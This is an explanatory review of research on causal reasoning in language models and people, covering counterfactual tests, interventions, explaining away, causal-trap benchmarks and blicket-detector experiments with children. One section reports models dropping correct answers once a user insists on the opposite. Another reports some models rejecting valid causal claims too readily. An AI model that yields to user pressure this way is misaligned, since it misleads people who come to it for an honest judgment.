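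However, besides using newer material than the older tests, the hard version adds false causal relationships designed to mislead, which could lower scores even on familiar stories. Correct answers could also come from recall of a general pattern, since CausalProbe-2024 rules out only recall of the particular story. A strike that delays trains in 2024 is a new event, but a model can answer correctly by applying what it already knows about how strikes delay trains.

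Chi and colleagues also argue that next-word prediction follows the order of words in a sentence, not the order of causes in the world. This is true, but it doesn't limit what a network can represent about a sentence it has processed.

The test is useful only for a short time, because later models may have 2024 news in their training data. More recently, Zhao and colleagues report that current models do well at picking the more likely cause or effect in short passages, but score much lower when they have to judge how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event.

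### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. These included arithmetic in unusual number bases, programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

In base 10, for example, 36 + 47 = 83. In base 9, the answer is 84, because a column carries over at nine instead of ten. The right-hand digits add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. The left-hand column then gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Someone who understands addition changes only the carrying rule. Most of these tasks are not about causes, but they test an ability that causal knowledge also requires, which is to change one part of a system while keeping the rest.

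GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did much worse under the altered rules, although they usually stayed above chance. To check that the models understood the new rules, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did badly on the main task.

The pattern of errors suggests that the models relied on memory. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Showing it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. However, models that did better under the usual rules generally also did better under the altered ones, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude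 that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

### Changing a question and changing it back

Writing altered questions with known answers takes a lot of work. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's conditions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The result is 1 if the first and third answers agree and 0 if they don't.

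Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30, leaving 18. If the baker had made 5 trays, 30 rolls would be left. Going back to 4 trays should give 18 again, but a model that doesn't reverse the change will answer 30.

On a set of school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. On short computer programs, the reverse was generally true.

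The check can also improve answers. If a model's first and third answers disagree, the model tries again until they match, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially raised most models' scores on maths problems with a new condition or irrelevant information added. Qwen models did worse on the problems with irrelevant information when the prompt included worked examples, and better when it contained only instructions. Only the Llama models improved on altered programs, and scores on the original maths problems rose little or not at all. All the models were small open ones, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

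The check is a weaker measure of causal reasoning than Lin and colleagues suggest. It never grades the second answer, so a model could say that 5 trays leave 40 rolls, return to 18 and still pass. The model could also copy its first answer, since all three answers normally appear in the same text. The researchers recognized the risk of copying when they used the check as a training reward, and they suggest running the three steps separately where this matters.

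### Finding the step that fails

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide counterfactual reasoning into four stages and test each one separately, giving the model the correct results of the earlier stages. In one example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam, and the question is what the student would have scored with tutoring.

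The model first identifies the variables: tutoring, family income, study time and exam score. It then draws the causal diagram, in which tutoring affects the score directly and through study time. Next it identifies the change, from no tutoring to tutoring. Finally it works out the consequences, which in the example are 9 hours of study and a score of 85.

The seven models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly scored above 0.9 when drawing the diagram and were generally good at identifying the change. They did worse on the final outcome, where F1 across 11 datasets ranged from 69 to 88 for GPT-5 and from 47 to 75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one of these datasets, the number-base arithmetic from Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65. Newer models therefore still made errors under altered rules, even when given the intermediate structure.

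These results don't establish that models understand causal diagrams but cannot use them. The diagrams all follow much the same template, so drawing one takes little discovery once the variables are known. A diagram also doesn't contain the rules for calculating study hours from tutoring and marks from study hours. The student's story doesn't determine an answer of 85, so answering 83 would not be a sign of bad reasoning. The arithmetic results are better evidence of a failure in the last stage, because the rules in those problems determine the answer.

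Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning about the missing values helped more than tools for identifying the variables. Combining the two raised GPT-5's final scores by 5 to 9 points on the four datasets where the researchers tried it. The easiest dataset for GPT-5 was CRASS, on which Kıcıman and colleagues had already found strong results for GPT models. Zhao and colleagues caution that a typical CRASS question changes a single premise and asks what would have followed, which is far simpler than most real counterfactuals.

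### Missing knowledge or fragile execution?

In many of these experiments, the evidence for a lack of understanding is a drop in scores. A drop may instead mean that a model has the knowledge but applies it unreliably, as when someone who understands addition makes mistakes in base 9. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

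*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. The researchers gave GPT-4o short stories that contradict common knowledge. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, and her happiness sharpens her mind. When asked whether the job led to happiness in a story like this, GPT-4o tended to rely on what is usually true and answer "no". But when the researchers asked it to write out the story's whole causal diagram and used a program to get the answer from the diagram, accuracy was about as high as for ordinary stories, so GPT-4o was able to extract the right structure from the unusual stories too.

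Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's comparison of two related models supports the same conclusion. They picked about 100 Corr2Cause items on which Llama 3.3 70B had made mistakes finding the links between variables. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is the same Llama model further trained in step-by-step reasoning, got all of them right. It repeatedly went back over individual links as it worked.

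The objection therefore refutes the strong claim that these models had only stored answers, but it is weaker evidence that they could use what they knew. GPT-4o could draw the correct diagram and then give an answer that contradicted it, and in Yamin and colleagues' experiments it tended to go wrong again when given both the diagram and the story. Knowledge that supports one kind of answer but not another does not meet the requirement that the same causal model serve prediction, explanation and action.

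People make mistakes under altered rules too, but few of these studies measured how many. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people may do worse when short of time and recover when they have time to think and revise. In Yamin and colleagues' study, three graduate students reconstructed the order of causes correctly in over 98 percent of 150 sampled stories. GPT-4o also did well on that task, so the result is little evidence of how people would have handled the questions GPT-4o got wrong. Psychologists have long known that people accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, which resembles GPT-4o's mistake. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered questions and enough time, and would record whether their wrong answers would have been right under the usual rules.

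## Do models separate seeing from doing?

Researchers have tested the first of the four criteria, separating seeing from doing, by giving people and language models much the same problems. Most of these problems state the causal structure, so the solver only has to use it correctly, without having to discover or remember it. For example, a solver should expect a storm after finding a barometer's needle low, but not after pushing the needle down.

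### Chimpanzees and invented substances

*Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. In the second, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan (a common cause). The other half learned that sonin causes pixin, which in turn causes xanthan (a chain). All the students then studied the same records of 20 animals. Pixin was high in half of the animals, and sonin and xanthan each matched pixin's level nine times out of ten.

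The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In the "seeing" question, all 20 happened to have high sonin. In the "doing" question, someone had raised their sonin.

If sonin merely turns out to be high, pixin is high with probability 0.9, whichever diagram is true. The probability of high xanthan is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 of the 20 animals.

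The two diagrams give different answers about doing. If pixin is a common cause, raising sonin from outside doesn't change pixin or provide evidence about its level. Pixin is still high in half of the animals, so the probability of high xanthan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 10 of the 20 animals. In the chain, the extra sonin affects xanthan through pixin, so the answer is still 16.

The students' average estimates were as follows, with the correct answers in brackets:

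| | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sonin found to be high | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Sonin raised from outside | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Sonin found to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Sonin lowered from outside | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

The chain controls for the possibility that the students distrusted every prediction from a variable that a person had tampered with. If they had, they would have given a low estimate for the chain too, and they didn't. They had also never seen an intervention on these substances. Stored associations between the substances can't explain the result, because both groups had the same records but gave different answers.

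The students did worse when the intervention lowered sonin. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that the students had trouble imagining what happens when a doctor lowers a level that is already normal. Individual answers also varied a lot. The common-cause group's average estimate was 9.0, with a standard deviation of almost 6, so an average close to 10 does not mean that most students answered 10.

The last two experiments tested whether students used the frequencies in the records as well as the diagram. In one, a bacterium gave dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies, and the students estimated how many of 20 dogs would have antibodies if a drug gave all of them stomach trouble. Students whose records showed the bacterium in 16 of 20 dogs estimated 13.3 on average, and those whose records showed it in 4 estimated 8.3. The correct answers were 15 and 5, so students accounted for how common the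 bacterium was, but not enough. When the records differed in how strongly the bacterium caused each symptom, the estimates differed in the right direction, but by much too little (7.3 and 8.6, where the correct answers were 5 and 10).

### GPT-3 and the wine casks

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) turned this task into a text prompt for GPT-3. They listed which of three substances, A, B and C, were in each of 20 wine casks, then gave the causal structure and asked how many of 20 new casks would contain C if someone had added B by hand.

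When Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that A was the common cause of B and C, it answered questions about interventions correctly. It also correctly gave a higher estimate for C when B was observed to be present, but failed to lower the estimate when B was observed to be absent. When the prompt instead described a chain from B through A to C, GPT-3 gave the same answers. It was evidently not using the causal information, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers in the common-cause version were probably accidental.

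GPT-3 did better on short stories. In one, it correctly answered questions about which of several pills had killed a man and whether he could have survived without taking one of them. When Binz and Schulz changed the problem from taking pills to switching on machines, GPT-3 got some questions wrong and contradicted itself in its explanations. This didn't surprise them, since they think it is hard or impossible to learn about interventions from passive streams of data.

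### Which links survive an intervention?

Models released soon afterwards did much better on a simpler test without numbers. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described a causal diagram to the model, told it that someone had set one of the variables, and asked whether one variable still affected another. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, setting B from outside removes the arrow from A to B. A then no longer affects B or C, but B still affects C.

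They define the *intervention effect* on a causal link as

(1 if the link exists before the intervention, otherwise 0) − (1 if it exists afterwards, otherwise 0).

The result is 1 if the intervention breaks the link and 0 if it doesn't. A model earns credit only if it is also right about the original diagram. Otherwise, it could earn credit for a result of 0 by wrongly answering that there was no link both before and after the intervention.

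The researchers used three diagrams: a single cause and effect, a chain, and a diagram in which A affects both B and C. With random letters as names, accuracy depended on the diagram and on which variable the intervention set:

- GPT-4 Turbo scored between 93 and 100 percent, and GPT-4o between 87 and 100 percent.
- GPT-4 was perfect except on the chain, where it scored between 78 and 96 percent.
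- GPT-3.5 ranged from 36 to 87 percent.
- Meta's Llama 2 ranged from 16 to 69 percent, and Llama 3 from 38 to 96 percent.

Kasetty and colleagues also tested whether remembered facts led models to wrong answers. They took variable names from a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs on which GPT-4 had scored 97 percent in a study by Kıcıman and colleagues. A model that relied on memory should still say that altitude affects temperature even after someone has fixed the temperature from outside. The GPT models mostly did about as well with these names as with letters. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lowest on familiar words in unfamiliar pairings. In the simplest diagram, after an intervention on the effect, GPT-4o scored 100 percent with letters and 73 percent with such pairings. The researchers tried only 15 sets of names for each question, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

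Success on this test shows that a model can apply a stated causal graph. The prompt lists every causal link and identifies the variable that someone has set, so a model can answer by crossing out the arrows that lead into that variable and checking whether a path remains. This is more than recalling facts, because the rule is correct about interventions and works for any letters. But a person who had never heard of air pressure could apply it to a diagram of the barometer. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would have drawn the right diagram itself, which it would need to do to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has described. The same limit applies to Waldmann and Hagmayer's students, who also received the diagram, although they had to work out the frequencies from the records. Learning an unknown causal rule from evidence is a separate ability that has to be tested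 separately.

### One effect, two possible causes

Another group of studies uses a *collider*, a structure in which two causes share an effect. Suppose a dog barks at the postman and at the neighbour's cat. Each turns up on half of all afternoons, independently of the other, and makes the dog bark with probability 0.8. The dog never barks for any other reason.

If both come, the dog stays quiet only if neither sets it off, so it barks with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If just one comes, the probability is 0.8. Each of the four combinations (both, only the postman, only the cat, neither) has a probability of 0.25, so the dog barks on

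0.25 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.64 of all afternoons.

The postman comes and the dog barks on 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44 of them. Someone who hears barking should therefore believe that the postman came with probability

P(postman | barking) = 0.44 / 0.64 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose this person looks out of the window and sees the cat. The cat already accounts for the barking, so there is less reason to suppose that the postman came too:

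P(postman | barking, cat) = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

This drop is called *explaining away*. Finally, suppose the dog barked because its owner told it to, and it would have barked on that command whoever was outside. The barking is then no evidence about the postman at all:

P(postman | do(barking)) = 0.5.

Someone who reasons by association alone gets the second figure wrong. Postmen are associated with barking, and barking with cats, so seeing the cat seems to make the postman more likely. The correct figure depends on the direction of the arrows. If the barking attracted both the cat and the postman, seeing the cat would not change the probability of the postman for someone who had already heard the dog.

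But explaining away is a weaker test than the chimpanzee task because it involves only observations. Someone with a complete record of past afternoons could calculate the 0.55 from it without knowing what causes what. The task does test causal reasoning when the participant has the diagram but no such record.

### How people and four models compare

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models collider problems that 48 New York University students had answered in an earlier experiment. The problems concerned economics, the weather and society. In one, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Other versions swapped high and low for some variables, so that high urbanization caused low mobility, for example. This made general knowledge less useful. For each of the 11 questions, the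 models were given the states of some variables and rated how likely another was on a scale from 0 to 100.

The problems gave no frequencies, so no numerical answer was uniquely correct. Dettki and colleagues measured how closely each language model's answers followed the students'. They also adjusted the probabilities in a collider model to match a participant's answers as closely as possible. A close match means that the answers could have come from one causal model, even if its probabilities are unrealistic.

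| | Correlation with people | Correlation with the fitted causal model | Explained away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | 0.89 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.88 | Yes, most strongly |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | No |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | 0.67 | No |
| People | | 0.78 | Weakly |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as *more* likely when the other was present, as the associative account predicts. They did this even when they had no information about the effect, in which case the presence of one cause should not change the probability of the other. The students made the second mistake too, though less severely.

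Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had the closer fit, but all the language models were probably drawing on what they knew about economics, weather and society. In the fitted models, the strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for every language model, on a scale from −3 to 3, but by only 0.12 for the average student. Nothing in the prompt implied that one cause was stronger. The students, unlike the language models, answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle and affected the comparison.

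### Do newer models reason better than people?

Most models now explain away. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) compared 30 models, counting some versions of GPT-5 more than once because they ran at different settings. Twenty-seven explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 also treated the two causes as completely independent when it had no information about the effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models that otherwise failed to explain away, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini.

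In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on harder versions of the problems, which replaced the variables' names with random ten-character strings, added irrelevant sentences, or did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in almost the same way throughout. Many other models explained away less when the prompt contained irrelevant text, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored the effect. The random strings are the most informative change, because a model can't have learned any associations between them and must use the structure in the prompt if it still explains away.

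It is less clear that these models reason *better* than people. The later studies describe the effect with a formula that allows for causes nobody has mentioned:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, each set to zero when that cause is absent, and b is the probability that something else produces the effect. In the dog example, m₁ and m₂ are both 0.8 and b is zero. If the dog barks, the probability that the postman came is 1 when there is no cat and 0.55 when there is one. The studies use this difference, 0.45, to measure explaining away.

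Suppose that on half of all afternoons something else, such as a noise in the street, would make the dog bark. With b = 0.5, the probability of the postman is 0.64 if there is no cat and 0.52 if there is one, so the gap shrinks to 0.12, close to the students' gap of about 0.1. A person who assumes many unmentioned causes can therefore be right to explain away very little. The causal model fitted to the students' answers did include more such causes than those fitted to most language models' answers.

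Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes. Considering them is often wise in real life. For example, a doctor who assumes that only the two diseases on a list can cause a fever will sometimes be badly wrong. But the students also mistakenly treated the two listed causes as related when they knew nothing about the effect, and unmentioned causes that act only on the effect would not justify this.

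### Seeing a cause where there is none

Models do worse when they have to judge from data whether there is a causal link at all. Suppose 80 patients take a remedy and 60 of them recover, while 20 patients go without and 15 of them recover. The *contingency* is the difference between the two recovery rates:

60/80 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.

People often conclude that a remedy works when the data don't support that conclusion, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of causality. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* reports a test with 1,000 medical scenarios in which the information did not support a causal link, but every language model tested inferred one.

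The result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. People are prone to the same illusion, and nobody infers that they have no grasp of causation. The result does show, as collider problems cannot, that a model can reason well from a causal diagram and still infer causal links too readily. It would also be wrong to conclude from such figures that the remedy does nothing, because it may have helped if the patients who took it were more seriously ill to begin with.

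### Causal traps

Real questions rarely come with a diagram, but the description of a situation often gives enough information to reject a bad causal claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,147 such cases from medicine, history, economics and other fields. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also tend to have more experience and stronger training routines. A model that concludes that the ball improves their scores has mistaken an association for the effect of an intervention.

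This mistake has become rare. On 1,360 cases designed to invite it, Geng and colleagues found these error rates:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo: 17.3 percent
- Llama 3.3 70B: 15.1 percent
- GPT-4 Turbo: 12.5 percent
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 7.7 percent
- GPT-5.2: 3.7 percent

A Claude Sonnet model did best, but the published sources differ on which version. Geng and colleagues list version 3.5 with 1.5 percent. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026), which reports results for the same number of cases, lists version 4.5 with 0.9 percent.

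The correct answer in all 1,360 cases is "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. Geng and colleagues therefore also tested models on 100 cases that included valid claims, such as ones based on randomized trials. GPT-5.2 accepted 90 percent of the valid claims and rejected all of the invalid ones, so it was not simply saying "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected all of the invalid claims, but it accepted only 60 percent of the valid ones, so some of its success with the traps may come from a general tendency to reject causal claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40 percent of the valid claims and even denied that striking a match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary.

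Some of the remaining errors may be due to doubtful answer keys. GPT-5.2's 3.7 percent error rate is only about 50 cases, so a few doubtful keys could matter. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models Chang tested got wrong, 33 were about history. For example, all six models agreed that the Weimar government's practice of printing money to cover its deficits caused the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. The keyed answer is "no" because the story includes no comparison with an alternative policy, but many economists would agree with the models. All six models got the same six cases wrong, and Chang marks three of them as needing another look.

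### Noticing the flaw and endorsing the claim

Models with low error rates on these traps may still fail to act on the flaws they identify. In another 1,000 cases, Geng and colleagues checked whether models named the flaw in an argument and whether their final answers took it into account. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the flaw in 77 to 91 percent of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then didn't account for it in their final answers. For example, GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth drives both chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a positive relationship between them.

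These figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates on the 1,360 traps, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 7.7 percent of cases. In this test, it identified the flaw but gave an answer that didn't fit that diagnosis in 51 percent of cases. The two tests use different selections of cases, and this one assesses whether the answer fits the model's own diagnosis. A hedged conclusion like GPT-4o's might therefore count as a failure, even though the model would answer "no" if it had to choose. But a user who reads the hedged conclusion could easily end up believing the claim about chocolate.

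### What happens when the user disagrees

Geng and colleagues also put pressure on models after their first answer, for instance by having the user assert the opposite. Accuracy on 304 cases changed as follows:

| | Before pressure | After pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% |
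| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75 percent of its correct answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 13 percent of its correct answers and corrected 65 percent of its wrong ones, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. GPT-3.5 improved because it corrected all of its wrong answers and abandoned only 21 percent of its correct ones. The scores after pressure therefore depend on how readily a model changes its answers, and in which direction, as well as on how well it reasons about causes.

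A model that gives in to a user may still have the causal knowledge behind its first answer, just as people sometimes abandon correct opinions under pressure. But giving in is a serious practical weakness, because people who ask whether a treatment works often already have an opinion, and a model that stops rejecting a bad causal claim when they insist on it is of little help to them.

Chang tried the opposite, challenging models on answers they had got wrong. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5 percent of its mistakes. It corrected 77.6 percent when the challenge named the error, such as a failure to consider selection bias. GPT-4 Turbo's figures were 31.4 and 90.5 percent. Chang takes this as evidence that stronger models resist vague challenges but respond to reasons. However, the specific challenges came from the answer key, so the models did not have to find the flaw themselves,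 which is the hardest part. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can usually use a causal objection once someone has supplied it.

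## What does the blicket detector show about children and adults?

The blicket detector tests whether a learner can work out an unknown causal rule from evidence, which most seeing-versus-doing problems do not test. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000), and researchers have since used it with toddlers, older children and adults.

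The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. The experimenter secretly controls it, for instance with a foot pedal. Blickets look no different from other objects, and both their name and their power to activate the box are invented, so children can't answer from what they already know. The experimenter also decides how often each object coincides with the lights, and can therefore compare cases where the associations are the same but the causes differ.

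Gopnik and Sobel tested children aged two to four. In one task, the children saw which objects set off the blicket detector and had to say which were blickets. In another, they were told which objects were blickets and had to predict which would set it off. Even the youngest children sometimes relied on an object's causal power when its colour and shape could have misled them. In a third task, an object coincided with the detector's lights without causing them, and this coincidence rarely led children to call it a blicket.

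### Screening off

In 2001, Gopnik, Sobel and two colleagues published a test for three- and four-year-olds that controls for frequency. Each child saw two sequences:

| On the machine | One-cause sequence | Two-cause sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | on | on, on, on |
| B alone | off | off, on, on |
| A and B together | on, on | not shown |

In both sequences, the machine worked all three times that A was on it and two of the three times that B was. But in the one-cause sequence, the machine worked with B on it only when A was on it too. A *screens off* B from the lights, meaning that once you know whether A is on the machine, knowing whether B is there doesn't help you predict whether the machine will work.

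In the one-cause sequence, children called A a blicket 96 percent of the time and B 41 percent. In the two-cause sequence, they called A a blicket 97 percent of the time and B 81.5 percent. Some of the 41 percent may reflect young children's habit of saying "yes" to questions. When 30-month-olds had to pick one of the two objects instead, they chose A 78 percent of the time after a one-cause sequence and about half the time after a two-cause sequence.

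The children might only have linked the word "blicket" with the lights, without thinking that blickets made the machine go. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore asked for an action. Object B did nothing on its own, and object A started the machine. With the machine still running, the experimenter put B back next to A and asked, "Can you make it stop?" Three- and four-year-olds removed only A 75 percent of the time. When B had also started the machine on its own, children most often removed both objects, doing so half the time.

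The children had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing an object, so they weren't copying. They had to combine what they had just learned about A with a general expectation that a machine stops when whatever drives it is gone. This is a simple case of predicting the effect of an intervention one has never seen. It shows that the children treated A as a way to control the machine, but it doesn't show how they singled out A, since a simple associative rule can also do that.

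### An object that isn't there

The standard associative rule comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. Each cue, here an object, has an associative strength V, which starts at zero. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × (λ − the summed strengths of the cues present),

where α is the learning rate and λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Learning therefore depends on surprise. In the one-cause sequence, A already predicts the lights by the time B joins it, so B gains little if the learning rate is high.

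Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) used a sequence called *backward blocking*, which this rule handles badly. A and B together start the machine twice, and then A starts it alone. With a learning rate of 0.3, A and B each have a strength of 0.30 after the first trial and 0.42 after the second. A's strength rises to 0.59 after the third trial, but would have fallen to 0.29 if A had failed to start the machine. B stays at 0.42 in both cases because the rule leaves absent cues unchanged.

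Someone reasoning about causes would treat these cases differently. If A doesn't start the machine alone, B must have started it earlier. If A does start it alone, A is enough to explain the earlier activation, and there is no longer any special reason to suspect B. This second inference is an example of explaining away in which the evidence about A alone arrives later.

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets*, work out how far belief in B should fall. Suppose each object is a blicket with probability p, independently of the others, and the machine works whenever at least one blicket is on it. At the start there are four possibilities:

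- Neither is a blicket: (1 − p)²
- Only A is: p(1 − p)
- Only B is: p(1 − p)
- Both are: p²

When A and B start the machine together, the first possibility drops out. The other three add up to p(2 − p), and the two in which B is a blicket add up to p, so

P(B is a blicket | A and B worked) = p / p(2 − p) = 1 / (2 − p).

When A then works alone, "only B" drops out too, which leaves

P(B is a blicket | A also worked alone) = p² / (p(1 − p) + p²) = p.

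Belief in B goes back to where it started. How big a drop this is depends on how common blickets are:

| | At the start | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (p = 1/6) | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Common (p = 5/6) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In the experiment, three- and four-year-olds always called B a blicket if A alone had failed to start the machine, but only 31 percent of the time if A alone had started it. When asked to make the machine go, they put B alone on it 84 percent of the time in the first case and 19 percent in the second, although they had never seen B on the machine by itself. The standard rule predicts no difference between the two cases.

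Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik also varied how common blickets were. Children first saw that either 2 or 10 of 12 identical objects from a box started the machine, and then saw the backward-blocking sequence with two more objects from the same box. Four-year-olds were unlikely to call B a blicket if blickets were rare and likely to do so if they were common. Three-year-olds did not seem to take how common blickets were into account. *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children are Bayesian* (Sobel and Munro, 2006) links this age difference to specific causal knowledge that develops between three and four. The calculation above needs such knowledge, because it assumes that a blicket always starts the machine.

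Griffiths and colleagues tried the same procedure on 60 college students, using a disguised coffee maker that supposedly detected pencils containing "super lead". Five groups saw different proportions of super pencils, from 2 in 12 to 10 in 12. The students then rated how likely pencils A and B were to be super pencils at the start, after both set off the detector together, and after A did so alone. Their 30 average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the calculated probabilities. The researchers set p to the proportion each group had seen, so they did not adjust the calculation to fit the ratings. A standard measure of causal strength that ignores this proportion correlated at only 0.33 with the ratings.

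The match is impressive, but it concerns group averages and doesn't mean that the students applied Bayes' rule in their heads. Griffiths and colleagues intend their model to describe the problem people solve and what a good solution looks like. They leave open which mental steps produce the answers.

### One blicket or two?

In the experiments so far, the rule was *disjunctive*, meaning that one blicket was enough to start the machine. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the machine starts only if all the blickets are on it together. A belief about which kind of rule to expect is an *overhypothesis*, because it carries over from one machine to the next.

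An overhypothesis changes how a learner interprets the evidence. Suppose object D does nothing alone, but D and F together start the machine. A learner who expects a disjunctive rule will conclude that only F is a blicket, while one who expects a conjunctive rule will conclude that both are.

*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) summarizes experiments by Lucas and colleagues (2014) and Gopnik and colleagues (2017) as showing that children can learn such overhypotheses from evidence, and that they learn unusual ones, including conjunctive rules, more readily than adults. One plausible explanation is that adults have spent decades with switches and buttons that work alone, so they need more evidence before they accept a conjunctive rule. An adult who misses the rule may therefore be reasoning causally from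 an expectation that is usually right. The same mistake by another learner doesn't necessarily show that it can't reason about causes.

### Choosing what to test

A learner who can choose what to put on the machine also has to decide which tests are worth running. With three objects, A, B and C, there are 11 distinct rules. Seven are disjunctive, one for each possible set of blickets (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC). Only four are conjunctive (AB, AC, BC and ABC), because a conjunctive rule with a single blicket is the same as a disjunctive one.

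Suppose the learner first tries A alone, and nothing happens. This rules out the four disjunctive rules under which A is a blicket and leaves seven rules. B alone also does nothing, which rules out two more. The five that remain are the disjunctive rule with C as the only blicket and the four conjunctive rules. If A and B together then start the machine, the only rule left is the conjunctive rule with A and B as the blickets.

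The *information gain* of a test measures how much it narrows down the possibilities. If all the remaining rules are equally likely, it is

log₂(rules left before the test / rules left after it).

The unit is the bit, and a test that halves the number of rules yields one bit.

| Test | Result | Rules left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | off | 7 | log₂(11/7) = 0.65 |
| B alone | off | 5 | log₂(7/5) = 0.49 |
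| A and B together | on | 1 | log₂(5/1) = 2.32 |

The third test yielded so much information partly by luck. The machine would have stayed off under four of the five remaining rules, and the gain would then have been only 0.32 bits. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average gain was 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. Testing A and C together would have been better, with an average gain of 0.97 bits, because the machine would turn on under two of the five rules and stay off under three.

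Putting all three objects on the machine starts it under every rule, so doing this reveals nothing about which rule is correct. But it is the best choice for a learner who only wants to see the lights. How a learner explores can therefore show whether it is trying to find out how the machine works or only to turn it on.

Kosoy and colleagues define the conjunctive rule slightly differently. In their version, at least two blickets must be on the machine to start it, even if there are three in total. The same three tests then leave two possible rules, because A and B would also start the machine if all three objects were blickets. Testing A and C together would distinguish the two rules.

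### How children explore

Kosoy and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual detector at a science museum. The children first watched a video of two other machines. Some saw a version showing that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, while the rest saw one that didn't establish how the machines worked. All the children then got a new machine with three new objects, two of them blickets, and tried to figure out how it worked.

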